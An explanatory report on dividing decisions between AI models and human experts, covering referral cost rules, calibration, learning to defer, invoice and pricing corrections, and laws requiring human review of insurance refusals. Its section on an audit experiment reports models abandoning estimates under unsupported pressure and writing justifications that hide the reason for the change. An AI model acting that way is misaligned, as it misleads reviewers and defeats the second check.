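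Referring a claim is worthwhile only if the expert is better than the model by enough to cover the cost of the labour. When the model has an 8% chance of error, it makes twice as many mistakes as the expert, but referring 100 such claims would cost $1,000 in labour and prevent only four mistakes, worth $800. If a wrong decision cost $2,000 instead, the threshold would fall to 4.5% and those claims should go to the expert. The threshold can never fall below the expert's error rate, e, because however expensive mistakes are, referring claims loses money when the model is wrong less often than the expert.

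If the insurer includes only its own losses in c_w, and not the claimant's, it will refer too few refusals to a person.

### What overconfidence costs

The insurer can apply this rule only if it knows p. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its results, so when it gives itself an 80% chance of being right, it is right on 80% of those claims. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims, and the model gets 98% of the 800 routine ones right and 80% of the 200 hard ones.

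| Model | What it refers | Cost of routine claims | Cost of hard claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Hard claims | $3,200 | $3,600 | $6,800 |
| Overconfident: states 95% on hard claims | Nothing | $3,200 | $8,000 | $11,200 |
| Underconfident: states 90% on routine claims | Everything | $14,400 | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Improved: right on 92% of hard claims | Nothing | $3,200 | $3,200 | $6,400 |

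Overconfidence costs this insurer $4,400, and underconfidence costs more because most claims are routine. With the improved model, referring the hard claims would cost $400 more than letting the model decide them.

The insurer can use past cases to correct a badly calibrated model. If the model reports 95% confidence on hard claims but gets only 80% of them right, software can replace 95% with 80% for those claims. This works only if the model gives hard claims a different figure from routine ones. If it reports 95% on all 1,000 claims, the corrected figure is 94.4% for every claim, which is accurate on average but useless for choosing which claims to refer to a person. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and Hou, 2026) studied a question-answering game and found that the models' reported confidence was near chance when people and AI disagreed, which is when a player most needs a reliable figure.

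### Eight models with different thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who also worked on the exceptions experiment, measured how language models choose whether to hand a decision to a person in *Act or Escalate* (2026). They asked eight models to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether the online lender LendingClub would approve an application, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. In a fifth task, which they analysed separately, they asked whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash.

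Each test had two turns. The model first made a prediction, usually with a hint (for example, that LendingClub approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700). It then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the hint and recorded how often each model escalated at each level. They fitted a line to these results to calculate the accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

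Their cost rule leaves out e, so a model should escalate when p is below 1 − c_l ÷ c_w. This makes sense for most of their tasks, because the right answer in those tasks is whatever people decided. For example, a model is right about a loan if it predicts the lender's decision, whether or not the borrower repaid. An insurer whose experts are sometimes wrong needs the longer rule, which includes e. The last column of the table shows how many times more a mistake would have to cost than a referral for each threshold to be correct.

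| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 referrals |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 referrals |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 referrals |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 referrals |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 referrals |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 referrals |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its answer were certain to be right. The insurer's model should decide only claims on which it is at least 91% likely to be right, so GPT-5-nano would suit the insurer, but only by luck. GPT-5-mini would usually decide a claim on which it had a 60% chance of being right, which would cost $80 on average, compared with $18 for escalating it. Caution also didn't consistently rise or fall with model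 size, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. If a model escalated as often as it had with a hint of 90% accuracy, they put its estimate at 90%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons (66%). Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

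GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated, with an average estimate of 80% for its own accuracy and an actual accuracy of 78%. A company that checked only the average would have missed that the model underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments.

The models escalated between 68% and 100% of the self-driving car dilemmas, with or without a hint. That is reassuring, but a dilemma about who should die is easy to recognise as one for a person to decide, unlike a merger of two grocers.

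None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026, so their thresholds will soon be of little use. But the thresholds differ between models, which is a good reason to measure a model's threshold before using it, and to measure again after switching to a new model.

### Teaching a model when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to change the threshold at which models escalate. They assumed that a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

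| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and the cost of a mistake | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| All three | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the cost made almost no difference unless it also reasoned before answering. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its choices did not improve. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because OpenAI doesn't let users switch its reasoning off completely.

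Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that used the accuracy given in the hint to calculate the expected cost of a mistake, then compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which was not in its training data.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the hint included the most important number, the accuracy. When the researchers removed that number, the model invented one, typically between 75% and 85%, and did the sums correctly. At a cost ratio of four, it was then right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to do the arithmetic but not to recognise cases it was likely to get wrong. An organisation would have to estimate the accuracy from its own past cases, and a rules engine could then apply the threshold.

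### Written rules for transfers

A policy can also state in words when to transfer a case, without using a probability. Tau-bench, a set of customer-service tests that the software company Sierra released in 2024, uses this method. One language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, and the model under test replies using the company's policy and database. Under the policy, the model must refuse requests that break the rules and transfer the customer to a person only if the request is outside what the model can do.

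Under such a policy, the model would refuse an airline passenger who wants to change a saver fare because his father is entering a hospice. The rules forbid the change, so the request doesn't qualify for a transfer, and no employee would hear about it. A company that wants its staff to see such cases needs to add an instruction, such as one to transfer any customer who gives a serious reason for breaking a rule.

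Tau-bench's original scoring mainly compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct version. A model that transfers a customer instead of paying a refund the policy allows will fail, because the refund is missing. But a refusal and a transfer both leave the database unchanged, so this comparison can't distinguish them, and a model can score well without transferring the right people.

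### Reviewers with different skills and limited time

Computer scientists were training software to choose between a model and an expert before language models took on such work. This is called learning to defer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju cite two early papers on it, *Predict Responsibly* by Madras and colleagues (2018) and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* by Mozannar and Sontag (2020). *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, describes the general form. A gate assigns each case to the model or the expert, and the system's loss is the error of whichever one decided. Training adjusts the model and the gate together to minimize the total loss.

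The gate improves on a fixed threshold because it can learn where the expert is weak. Suppose a model is right on 85% of both injury claims and flood claims, while the insurer's adjuster is right on 97% of injury claims but only 80% of flood claims. A rule based on the model's confidence would treat the two types alike. A gate trained on the adjuster's past decisions would send injury claims to the adjuster and leave flood claims to the model.

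Early versions did not limit how many cases the expert received. Under the insurer's 9% threshold, 200 of every 1,000 claims go to its experts, who may have time for only 100. If the model has a 30% chance of error on 100 of these 200 claims and a 10% chance on the other 100, a referral saves $42 per claim in the first group and $2 per claim in the second. The experts should review the first group, and the insurer loses only $2 per claim by letting the model decide the rest.

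In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves and colleagues introduced a method called DeCCaF. It estimates how likely people are to make a mistake on each case, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of mistakes within everyone's workload limits. It can weight a missed fraud more heavily than a false alarm. Earlier methods needed predictions from multiple people for every training case, but DeCCaF needs only one. In fraud-detection tests with teams of nine analysts, it reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average.

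Those analysts were simulated. In a paper on a tool for creating artificial experts, Alves, Leitão and colleagues explain that real experts' decisions are expensive to collect, so researchers often test these systems on simplistic imitations.

Experts also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the typical number. The paper's system, FALCON, counts the cases it has already referred in a session. It models experts as improving slightly while they warm up and then declining. In the cost rule, this means that e, the expert's error rate, rises during the day. If the insurer's expert is wrong 4% of the time in the morning and 12% in the late afternoon, the threshold rises from 9% to 17%, and a claim with a 15%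 chance of error is worth referring only in the morning.

FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods on four sets of images, whatever share of the work the model did. But Zhang and colleagues simulated the experts too, and assumed that their accuracy depended only on workload. Images that were hard for the model were therefore no harder than others for the experts, which makes referral look better than it probably is. The experts also never recovered from fatigue during a session, although an employer could give a tired reviewer a break.

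### Which statements to leave to people

In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, more than 1,500 Americans judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and earned a bonus for each correct answer. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates by grouping GPT-4o's raw scores and replacing each score with the share of statements in its group that were true.

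When GPT-4o gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, while GPT-4o could only have guessed. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements GPT-4o rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested them on new participants.

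| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without GPT-4o's estimates | 68.9% |
| People with its estimates | 72.3% |
| People with one of three rough estimates | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements beat both people and GPT-4o. Unlike MASAI's procedure, it left some cases to the software alone.

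People did worse than they could have because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weigh the software's estimates properly would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had the opposite problem. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice.

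GPT-4o was old by 2026, so the researchers estimated the effect of replacing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. They kept their measurements of human accuracy and changed only the model's estimates. With web search, Sol alone is right on 86.4% of statements. The most accurate division of work would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but it would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than Sol alone. If people had to decide every statement while seeing Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

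These figures ignore the cost of labour. With GPT-4o, at the insurer's prices, the company would pay $4,550 for people to review 455 of every 1,000 statements and prevent 23 mistakes worth $4,600 in total, so it would roughly break even. With Sol, it would pay $1,390 for 139 reviews and prevent four mistakes worth $800 in total. It could do better by referring only the few statements on which Sol is most uncertain. Professional fact-checkers might also prevent more mistakes than the participants did, which would make more referrals worthwhile.

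Human review also helped most with uncertain cases in a simulation of prison-diversion decisions. Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines* describes this work by Zhiqiang Zhang, Pengyi Shi and Amy Ward on an Illinois programme that admits some offenders as an alternative to prison. Their model ranked candidates by how much the public could be expected to benefit from giving each one a place.

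Zhang, Shi and Ward assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, but even then a correction could cause new errors. If a reviewer rightly rejects someone the model would have admitted, the free place may go to the next person on the list, whom the model may also have ranked too high. The cost rule doesn't account for this because it treats each case separately. Where places are limited, the reviewer should also check whoever would get the free one.

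### What a falling referral rate means

Suppose the insurer updates its model, and referrals fall from 2,000 to 800 out of 10,000 claims a month. This saves the insurer $12,000 a month in labour. The new version may have learned to decide the other 1,200 claims correctly, or it may be overconfident and get 20% of them wrong, making 240 mistakes a month. The referral rate is the same either way, and the experts can't tell the difference because they never see those claims.

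*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a common way for a language model to hand a decision to a person. One model writes an answer, a second model scores it, and the first revises it until the score is high enough for release. Answers that don't pass within the allowed number of attempts go to a person, so allowing more attempts means that more answers pass and fewer reach a person. But the scoring model can pass an answer that uses figures from the wrong year, so a higher pass rate doesn't prove that the answers are right.

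Cho and Sun's remedy is to have experts check a sample of passing answers before the system goes into use, and to set the passing score and the number of attempts based on the results. They tested this on questions about financial reports, allowing errors in at most 5% of released answers. As experts checked more answers, the share the system could release without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, with an error rate of about 1.2%. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

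They also prove that extra output from the software can't replace the experts' checks, because a good system and a bad one can produce identical scores. The number of checks needed grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, so a system whose error rate is one percentage point below the limit needs about four times as many as one two points below it. In the easiest case, experts check 59 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the error rate were 5% or more.

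This guarantee holds only while the software stays the same and the cases resemble those in the sample. The insurer has just changed its model, so it needs to audit claims that the new version decided alone. A simple random sample is a slow way to do this. If the new version is good, it decides about 2% of its 9,200 unreferred claims wrongly, and if it is overconfident, about 4.3%. An audit of 100 claims would be expected to find roughly two mistakes or four, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 500 claims, the expected numbers are 10 and 22, which are much easier to tell apart.

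The insurer can learn more from fewer files by running the old version on the same claims and picking out the 1,200 that it would have referred but the new version did not. A random 100 of these should contain about two mistakes if the new version is good and about 20 if it is overconfident. Auditing them would cost $1,000, a small part of the monthly saving. The audit should also include a few claims from outside the 1,200, since both versions may miss a new kind of exception.

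The auditor should decide each claim before seeing the model's answer, or automation bias will cause the auditor to miss some of the model's mistakes. A second expert should then review the claims on which they disagree. An expert who is wrong 4% of the time will disagree with a perfect model on four claims in 100, and the insurer might blame the model for them. Agarwal and colleagues found the same problem when they examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer. For 12 of them, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous.

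## Invoices, prices and audit estimates: experts correct the system's work

An insurer that audits its model's decisions learns how often the model is wrong. It can also feed the auditors' corrections back into the software so that later claims need fewer corrections. Vendors of accounts-payable software already do this, because clerks correct large numbers of similar invoices every day.

### What a clerk adds to an invoice

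A property management company might receive 100,000 invoices a year from hundreds of suppliers, for work on dozens of buildings. Before paying one, an accounts-payable clerk has to "code" it by choosing the company's internal codes for the supplier, the building, and the ledger account to charge, such as repairs or gardening. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026), an essay by a computer scientist at Northeastern University, points out that suppliers don't know these codes, so invoices almost never show them. Software can read the date and total from the page, but it has to infer the codes from the description of the work and from earlier invoices.

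Earlier invoices are an unreliable guide, partly because clerks code similar ones differently and partly because the invoices leave out the clerk's reasons. The essay gives a hypothetical bill for tea, cookies and plates at $10 each. The clerk charged $20 to one account and $10 to another. The food may have gone to one account and the plates to the other, but the record would look the same if the clerk had charged the tea to one account and the cookies and plates to the other.

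*Learning from Accountants* (2026), by the same author, proposes that software should predict every code, assign a confidence level to each, handle the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a clerk. PredictAP's *26.1 Winter Product Updates* describes such a system for property companies. The system holds an invoice for review if its confidence in the building or the ledger account is low. *Opinion Corner*, the web page for the essays, discloses that the author has worked with PredictAP since 2021 and spent a sabbatical year on its engineering team. The essays explain the design but report no measurements of how well it works.

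They are also unclear about whether a clerk approves every invoice or only the uncertain ones, which would leave confident mistakes uncorrected.

An invoice can contain a mistake even when the system is confident about each field. *Bot Confidence Level*, a help page from the software company Auditoria.AI, gives 0.7 as the typical confidence threshold for fields such as the supplier's name. If three fields each have a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent, all three will be right on only 34% of invoices (0.7³). Even at 95% per field, about one invoice in seven will contain a mistake. Auditoria also checks that the net amount and the tax add up to the total, which needs no confidence score.

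Software can also refer a single field to a person by leaving it blank. Mittal, Mauch and John (2026) explain in *Null over wrong* that the payments company BILL prefers a blank to a doubtful value because a wrong value causes trouble later, when somebody tries to reconcile the accounts.

### How a correction returns to the software

When a clerk changes a code, the correction shows that the software's prediction was wrong and supplies a better answer. The software can also treat a long pause over a field as a sign of doubt, or ask the clerk what information would have helped. PredictAP retrains its models on customers' corrections every day, according to *Learning from Accountants*. Software that learns too quickly copies a clerk's slip, but if it learns too slowly, the clerk has to keep correcting the same mistake.

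Suppose the software codes an $1,800 bill for a new water heater as repairs, and the clerk changes it to building improvements. The correction alone doesn't show whether the clerk changed it because the heater is new, because the bill is over $1,000, or because this plumber only does large jobs. A written reason would help, as in the experiment on exceptions. The essay also suggests showing the clerk a similar invoice that somebody coded differently. If the same plumber's $1,200 repair of an old heater stayed under repairs, neither the amount nor the plumber can be the reason.

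Corrections don't always reduce the clerk's work. According to *Accounts Payable*, the documentation of an Intacct accounting product, the software learns from reviewed transactions to stop predicting tax details when one line of a bill has several, which leaves more to the clerk.

### Pricing policies as decision trees

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions*, describe a system in which a correction also shows which step went wrong. The system prices group bookings for a state-owned tourism company with seven scenic areas and more than 1,000 active pricing policies. New policies often contain conditions that nobody anticipated. With a rules engine, a developer had to turn each policy into code and sometimes change the database and the order form too.

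The new system turns a policy into a decision tree in four steps:

1. A language model reads the policy and matches the services it mentions, such as a cable car ride, to the company's catalogue.
2. The model extracts the conditions and prices and arranges them in a tree, in which every path ends in exactly one price.
3. Ordinary software checks the tree for problems such as missing fields, implausible prices and contradictory rules.
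4. A manager reviews the tree, edits it if necessary and publishes it.

Orders usually arrive as screenshots of chat messages. The language model extracts the dates, the group size and the services. Ordinary software works out which of the company's products could cover those services, and discards any tree that doesn't apply to that date or type of customer. The model then chooses a path through a remaining tree and points to the words in the order that support its choice. Ordinary software calculates the total.

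An employee, called an operator, can correct the input data, the tree or the path. For example, a travel agency might book a cable car ride and a boat trip for 32 veterans on 3 October.

| Stage | Price per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Software's quote for both services | $20 + $15 | $1,120 |
| Operator corrects the data: no boat trip | $20 | $640 |
| Operator changes the tree: holiday policy, not autumn policy | $24 | $768 |
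| Operator changes the path: veterans' price, not group price | $16 | $512 |

The agency had cancelled the boat trip by phone, so the operator removes it. Two policies cover that date, and the operator knows the holiday one takes priority. The operator has also seen the veterans' identity cards, which the order did not mention. Each correction selects another option and the software recalculates the price, so the operator never types one in. If no published tree contains the right price, a manager has to fix the policy first.

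### Why the language model does no arithmetic

A language model that wrote the price itself could invent a figure or get the total wrong, and an auditor would struggle to trace the mistake. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model choose only a path, so every price comes from a published policy and anyone can recalculate the total. They checked 2,598 prices and found no "fatal numeric errors", which they define as invalid units, wrong totals or prices that no verified policy supports.

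This result follows from the design and does not mean the prices were right. The $1,120 quote for the veterans contains no fatal numeric error either. Of the 2,598 unit prices, 384 (14.8%) did not match the company's records because the model selected a different path.

The model also copies prices from the policy documents into the trees. If it misreads $60 as $50, the automatic checks may let the error through because $50 is still plausible. The mistake will then affect every order that follows that path. The manager's review is the main protection against this, but adding a policy now takes about one minute, down from twenty, which leaves little time to check a document that will set prices for a whole season.

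### Half the orders still needed a correction

The system processed 3,960 orders between July and December 2025, of which 3,842 were screenshots. Operators changed the list of services in 48% of the screenshot orders and switched the product or bundle in another 3%, so more than half the screenshot orders needed a correction before anyone considered the path. Operators changed the tree in 5.7% of the rest. The 14.8% error rate for paths covers only the easier orders that remained, and only those whose dates and group sizes matched the records.

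Many of these corrections were needed because travel coordinators had left services out of the order or changed their plans after sending it. Zhang and colleagues classify such orders as underspecified and separate them from selection errors, in which the model picks the wrong path. Some wrong prices came from garbled screenshots. Others involved discounts that require evidence missing from the order, such as a military identity card, and the researchers suggest marking those paths as needing proof.

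The company cut its order-management team from 15 to 20 people down to three, and the time per order fell from about ten minutes to two or three. But 3,960 orders at ten minutes each take 660 hours, which is less than one full-time employee works in six months. Faster handling of these orders can't explain a cut of at least twelve people, so the old team presumably had other work.

The system stores the model's original answer next to the operator's correction. Each correction belongs to a particular step, so developers can see whether to improve how the system reads orders or how it chooses paths. Zhang and colleagues use the records to revise the model's instructions and, according to their abstract, to fine-tune it, but they don't report how much either has helped.

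A company should sort these records before training a model on them. The veterans' order did not mention identity cards, so a model that learned from the order and its final price might start giving the discount without proof. The cancelled boat trip would teach the model nothing about reading orders, because the software had read the message correctly.

### An audit model under pressure

A tourism operator replaces the software's choice, but a reviewer who disagrees with a language model can also ask it to recheck its answer. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested how models respond when the reviewer gives no reason.

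The models played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for unpaid customer bills, obsolete stock or warranty claims. In one of the six cases, the company had recorded $850,000 for unpaid bills, but the audit team expected between $1.9 million and $2.0 million. The model saw the company's explanation and, in half the trials, three supporting documents, then gave its own estimate.

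The model then received a message that someone considered the estimate too high or too low, with a request to reconsider but no new information. That person was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). The study tested each message 36 times in each of twelve settings, which covered eight models and different amounts of reasoning.

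Wang measured revisions as a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the middle of the audit team's range. The gap is $1.1 million in the example, so a 10% revision is $110,000. A minus sign means the estimate moved towards the client's lower figure. The table gives average revisions for the eight models, with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Partner: too high | Partner: too low | Outside reviewer: too high | Outside reviewer: too low | CFO: too high | CFO: too low |
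|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | +14 | 0 | +12 | 0 | +3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −7 | +16 | 0 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | +10 | −1 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 | +30 | −2 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 | +30 | −20 | +17 | −12 | +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −59 | +77 | −57 | +59 | +3 | +71 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −41 | +33 | −49 | +41 | −6 | +9 |

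The GPT-6 models and Opus mostly changed their estimates only when the partner wanted a more cautious one. The other four changed theirs whether the partner wanted more or less caution. Qwen's figures are the least reliable, because its estimates also moved by about 15% after a neutral request to confirm or revise them.

Most models resisted the client's CFO. The GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered an estimate because the CFO called it too high. The outside reviewer influenced the models about as much as the fellow associate did, or more, although only the associate belonged to the firm. The models seem to have given less weight to the opinions of people with a stake in the result.

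In some messages, the partner also hinted at a promotion or the CFO hinted at a job. Compared with an irrelevant remark of similar length, these hints reduced revisions by about six percentage points and made the models more likely to escalate. Sol escalated every time the CFO hinted at a job, while Sonnet did so in 19% of trials. Both hints also praised the model's work, which may partly explain the smaller revisions.

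### How two checks become one

Suppose a model estimates $1.95 million for the unpaid bills. The partner says this is too high but gives no reason. The model lowers its estimate by $220,000, Sonnet's average revision in that situation, to $1.73 million, and writes a justification based on the client's documents. Anyone who later reads the file will see an estimate that appears to support the partner's view, although the partner's opinion alone produced the change.

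A second check is useful because it can disagree with the first. If the model had kept its estimate when challenged, somebody would have had to look for evidence to resolve the disagreement. Wang found that the revised justifications usually cited the case materials and mentioned the challenger only in a minority of cases, so someone reading the file usually could not tell that the model had changed its estimate in response to a challenge. Disagreement also disappears when reviewers defer to the model because of automation bias. A firm with both problems could record agreement on nearly every estimate and learn little from it.

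The partner may be right. Wang's cases have no correct answer, so the experiment measures how far the models' answers moved, not whether they became less accurate. An experienced partner's doubt can also be a good reason to look at an account again. But if the doubt rests on a fact, such as a large customer's recent payment, the partner can state that fact so that the model and any later reader can take it into account.

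The models did respond to evidence. When the client's explanation came with the three documents, first estimates in most settings were between 20 and 70 percentage points closer to the client's figure. A model that never revised its estimates would be as little use as one that revised them whenever challenged. Wang proposes telling the model to treat an unsupported challenge as a request for evidence, though nobody has tested this on these cases. Wang would also keep the whole exchange in the audit file, as the pricing system keeps the original answer beside the correction.

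When a client is likely to contest an estimate, a firm could use a model that has proved hard to sway in tests. It would have to repeat those tests after every model update. It would also have to test how the model responds to arguments, because the CFO in Wang's study only stated a disagreement, whereas a real CFO would give reasons for it.

### Who keeps the knowledge

*Depth Over Breadth* (2026), from the same series as the invoice essays, describes experts' corrections as feedback "harvested for free" and argues that whoever understands a problem most deeply owns its value. The second claim is doubtful for a clerk, whose corrections stay in the software after the clerk leaves. PredictAP advertises this as a benefit to companies, which no longer lose their knowledge of how to code invoices when experienced staff retire. But the clerk has less to bargain with once the corrections are in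 the software, and no obvious reason to volunteer the explanations that would make them more useful.

The essay answers that new problems will keep appearing and that regulation and business needs will still require human judgement. This may protect the profession better than it protects individual clerks, since a company with fewer uncertain invoices needs fewer people to review them. The clerks who stay will also get less of the routine practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed.

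The employer may not control the knowledge either. It has its old invoices, but the vendor runs the model that learned from them. A company that wants to change vendors later should make sure its contract lets it keep the corrections and any reasons clerks gave for them.

### When the policy changes

A correction can keep affecting how invoices are coded after the policy behind it has changed. PredictAP describes a specialist who follows past invoices from before a building's ownership changed. Software can make the same mistake. Suppose a building's monthly gardening bills went to account A for two years, and the new owner wants them in account B from January. Software that copies the most common account among the last five bills will get January, February and March wrong. After those three corrections, it will switch to account B in April. Software that copies only the latest bill would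 need one correction, but it would also repeat any mistake in that bill.

The tourism company's policies have validity dates, so its software ignores them once they expire. Corrections need similar treatment, and a company can remove outdated corrections before it retrains the model if it records which policy each one relied on. In the gardening example, a manager could also change the account once, in a written rule, so that the clerk wouldn't have to make any of the three corrections.

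### Faults in the rules themselves

An expert's correction fixes one case, but the error may come from a faulty rule. Bergström's *The best bug reports were written by the suspect* describes an online shop whose rules engine held risky orders for human review. The reviewers received too many false alarms, so the developers added a language model that gave a second opinion with written reasons, while the reviewers still made every decision.

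When a reviewer disagreed with the model, the developers sometimes investigated, and about half of those investigations found a fault in the shop's own code. The code treated invoices as overdue on the day they were due. It also counted prepaid orders that had not yet shipped as unpaid credit, and one data field had always contained zero. These findings come from a developer's short account of one system, which doesn't give the number of investigations, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

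The faults had survived for years even though people were reviewing the orders. A reviewer who sees a false "overdue" warning can release the order in a few seconds and move on. If the shop had trained a model on those decisions, the model might have learned to ignore the due-date warning. Fewer orders would then have been referred to reviewers, but the faulty rule would have remained and affected any other software that used it.

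To find such faults, a company has to ask why experts keep making the same correction. Before using the corrections for training, it could group them by the rule involved and have a developer examine any rule that experts often overturn. The shop's developers could also look for clues in the model's written reasons, which showed which facts it had received. If the model had revised its opinion whenever a reviewer objected, as several of Wang's models did when the partner objected, the developers would have had fewer disagreements to investigate.

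## Laws that require a human decision or review

The companies described so far mostly chose how much a person should check, but for some decisions legislators have decided this for them. Some laws require a person to make any decision that could harm someone, such as refusing treatment. Others let software decide but give the affected person a right to human review afterwards. A few require competent people to supervise the system but not to look at every case.

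These laws differ widely, as one example shows. An insurer receives a request for the knee MRI described earlier, which it covers only after six weeks of physical therapy. A language model misses the scanned letter that records the therapy and proposes a refusal. A doctor who works for the insurer and has the right specialty reads the model's summary and confirms the refusal after one minute. She has the authority to approve the scan, but her workload leaves her no time to open the patient's record, which contains the letter.

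### Medicaid's rule and four recommendations

If a private plan runs the patient's Medicaid coverage, a federal regulation, 42 CFR 438.210(b)(3), requires that any decision to refuse a service, or to approve less than the patient's doctor asked for, "be made by an individual who has appropriate expertise". The insurer's doctor has that expertise and made the decision, so the refusal seems to comply, although the quoted requirement doesn't oblige her to read the patient's record.

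MACPAC points out a more basic gap. The word "individual" implies a person, but the regulation does not expressly forbid software to refuse a request. Where a state runs Medicaid itself and pays doctors directly, which is called fee-for-service, no equivalent rule exists. In June 2026 the commission made four recommendations:

1. The federal agency CMS should issue guidance that a qualified person must review and authorise every medical refusal by a managed care plan, that software may not refuse alone, and that each refusal must rest on an individual assessment of medical need.
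2. CMS should amend the fee-for-service regulations so that a qualified person must make medical refusals there too.
3. CMS should explain how states can use their existing inspections and annual reports to oversee plans' automation.
4. States should change their contracts with plans to require disclosure of how the plans use automation, including how they test and supervise it.

These recommendations are not binding. If CMS adopted the first, the one-minute refusal would be harder to defend, because the doctor assessed a summary rather than the patient's needs. But MACPAC expects plans to change little, because the plans say clinicians already make every medical refusal. The third and fourth recommendations may therefore matter more. States must hire outside organisations to inspect their plans, but federal guidance does not require the inspectors to judge whether refusals were clinically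 right. A state could ask them to do so, starting by reading the letters.

### What four states require before a refusal

State legislatures have moved faster than CMS. The table shows how four state laws would apply to the knee scan, assuming the state regulates the patient's insurance.

| Law | In force | What a medical refusal requires | The one-minute refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Since January 2025 | A competent licensed professional considers the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history | Almost certainly illegal |
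| Arizona HB 2175 | After June 30, 2026 | The medical director reviews it individually, using independent medical judgement | Probably illegal |
| Iowa HF 2635 | Limit on AI from July 2026, rules on reviewers from January 2027 | AI is not the sole basis, and a doctor in a similar specialty decides and signs | Unclear |
| Georgia SB 444 | From January 2027 | A person conducts a review in which a clinical peer takes part | Probably legal |

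California's law comes closest to describing what a review is. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) requires a licensed professional to reach the decision "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The insurer's doctor read only the model's account of these. The regulator can fine an insurer for each failure.

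Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) forbids the medical director to "rely solely on recommendations from any other source", which includes a model's summary. An earlier version expressly banned the use of AI to refuse claims, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives, but the enacted law does not mention AI. Its wording also covers a refusal suggested by a nurse or by a rules engine such as Cigna's PxDx, which Cigna insists is not AI, although MACPAC lists Arizona among the states that regulate only AI-based tools.

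Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* lets AI do the initial review of a request but not serve as the "sole basis" for refusing it. If the reviewing doctor agrees to a refusal after reading only the AI's summary, the insurer could argue that her agreement is a second basis, and the patient could reply that the doctor had no basis of her own. From January 2027, the reviewer must also practise in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting doctor and sign a statement of reasons, and the patient's doctor must receive an attestation of the reviewer's expertise. Neither document establishes what the reviewer read. The law spells out a duty to consider medical records only for appeals, which a different reviewer must handle.

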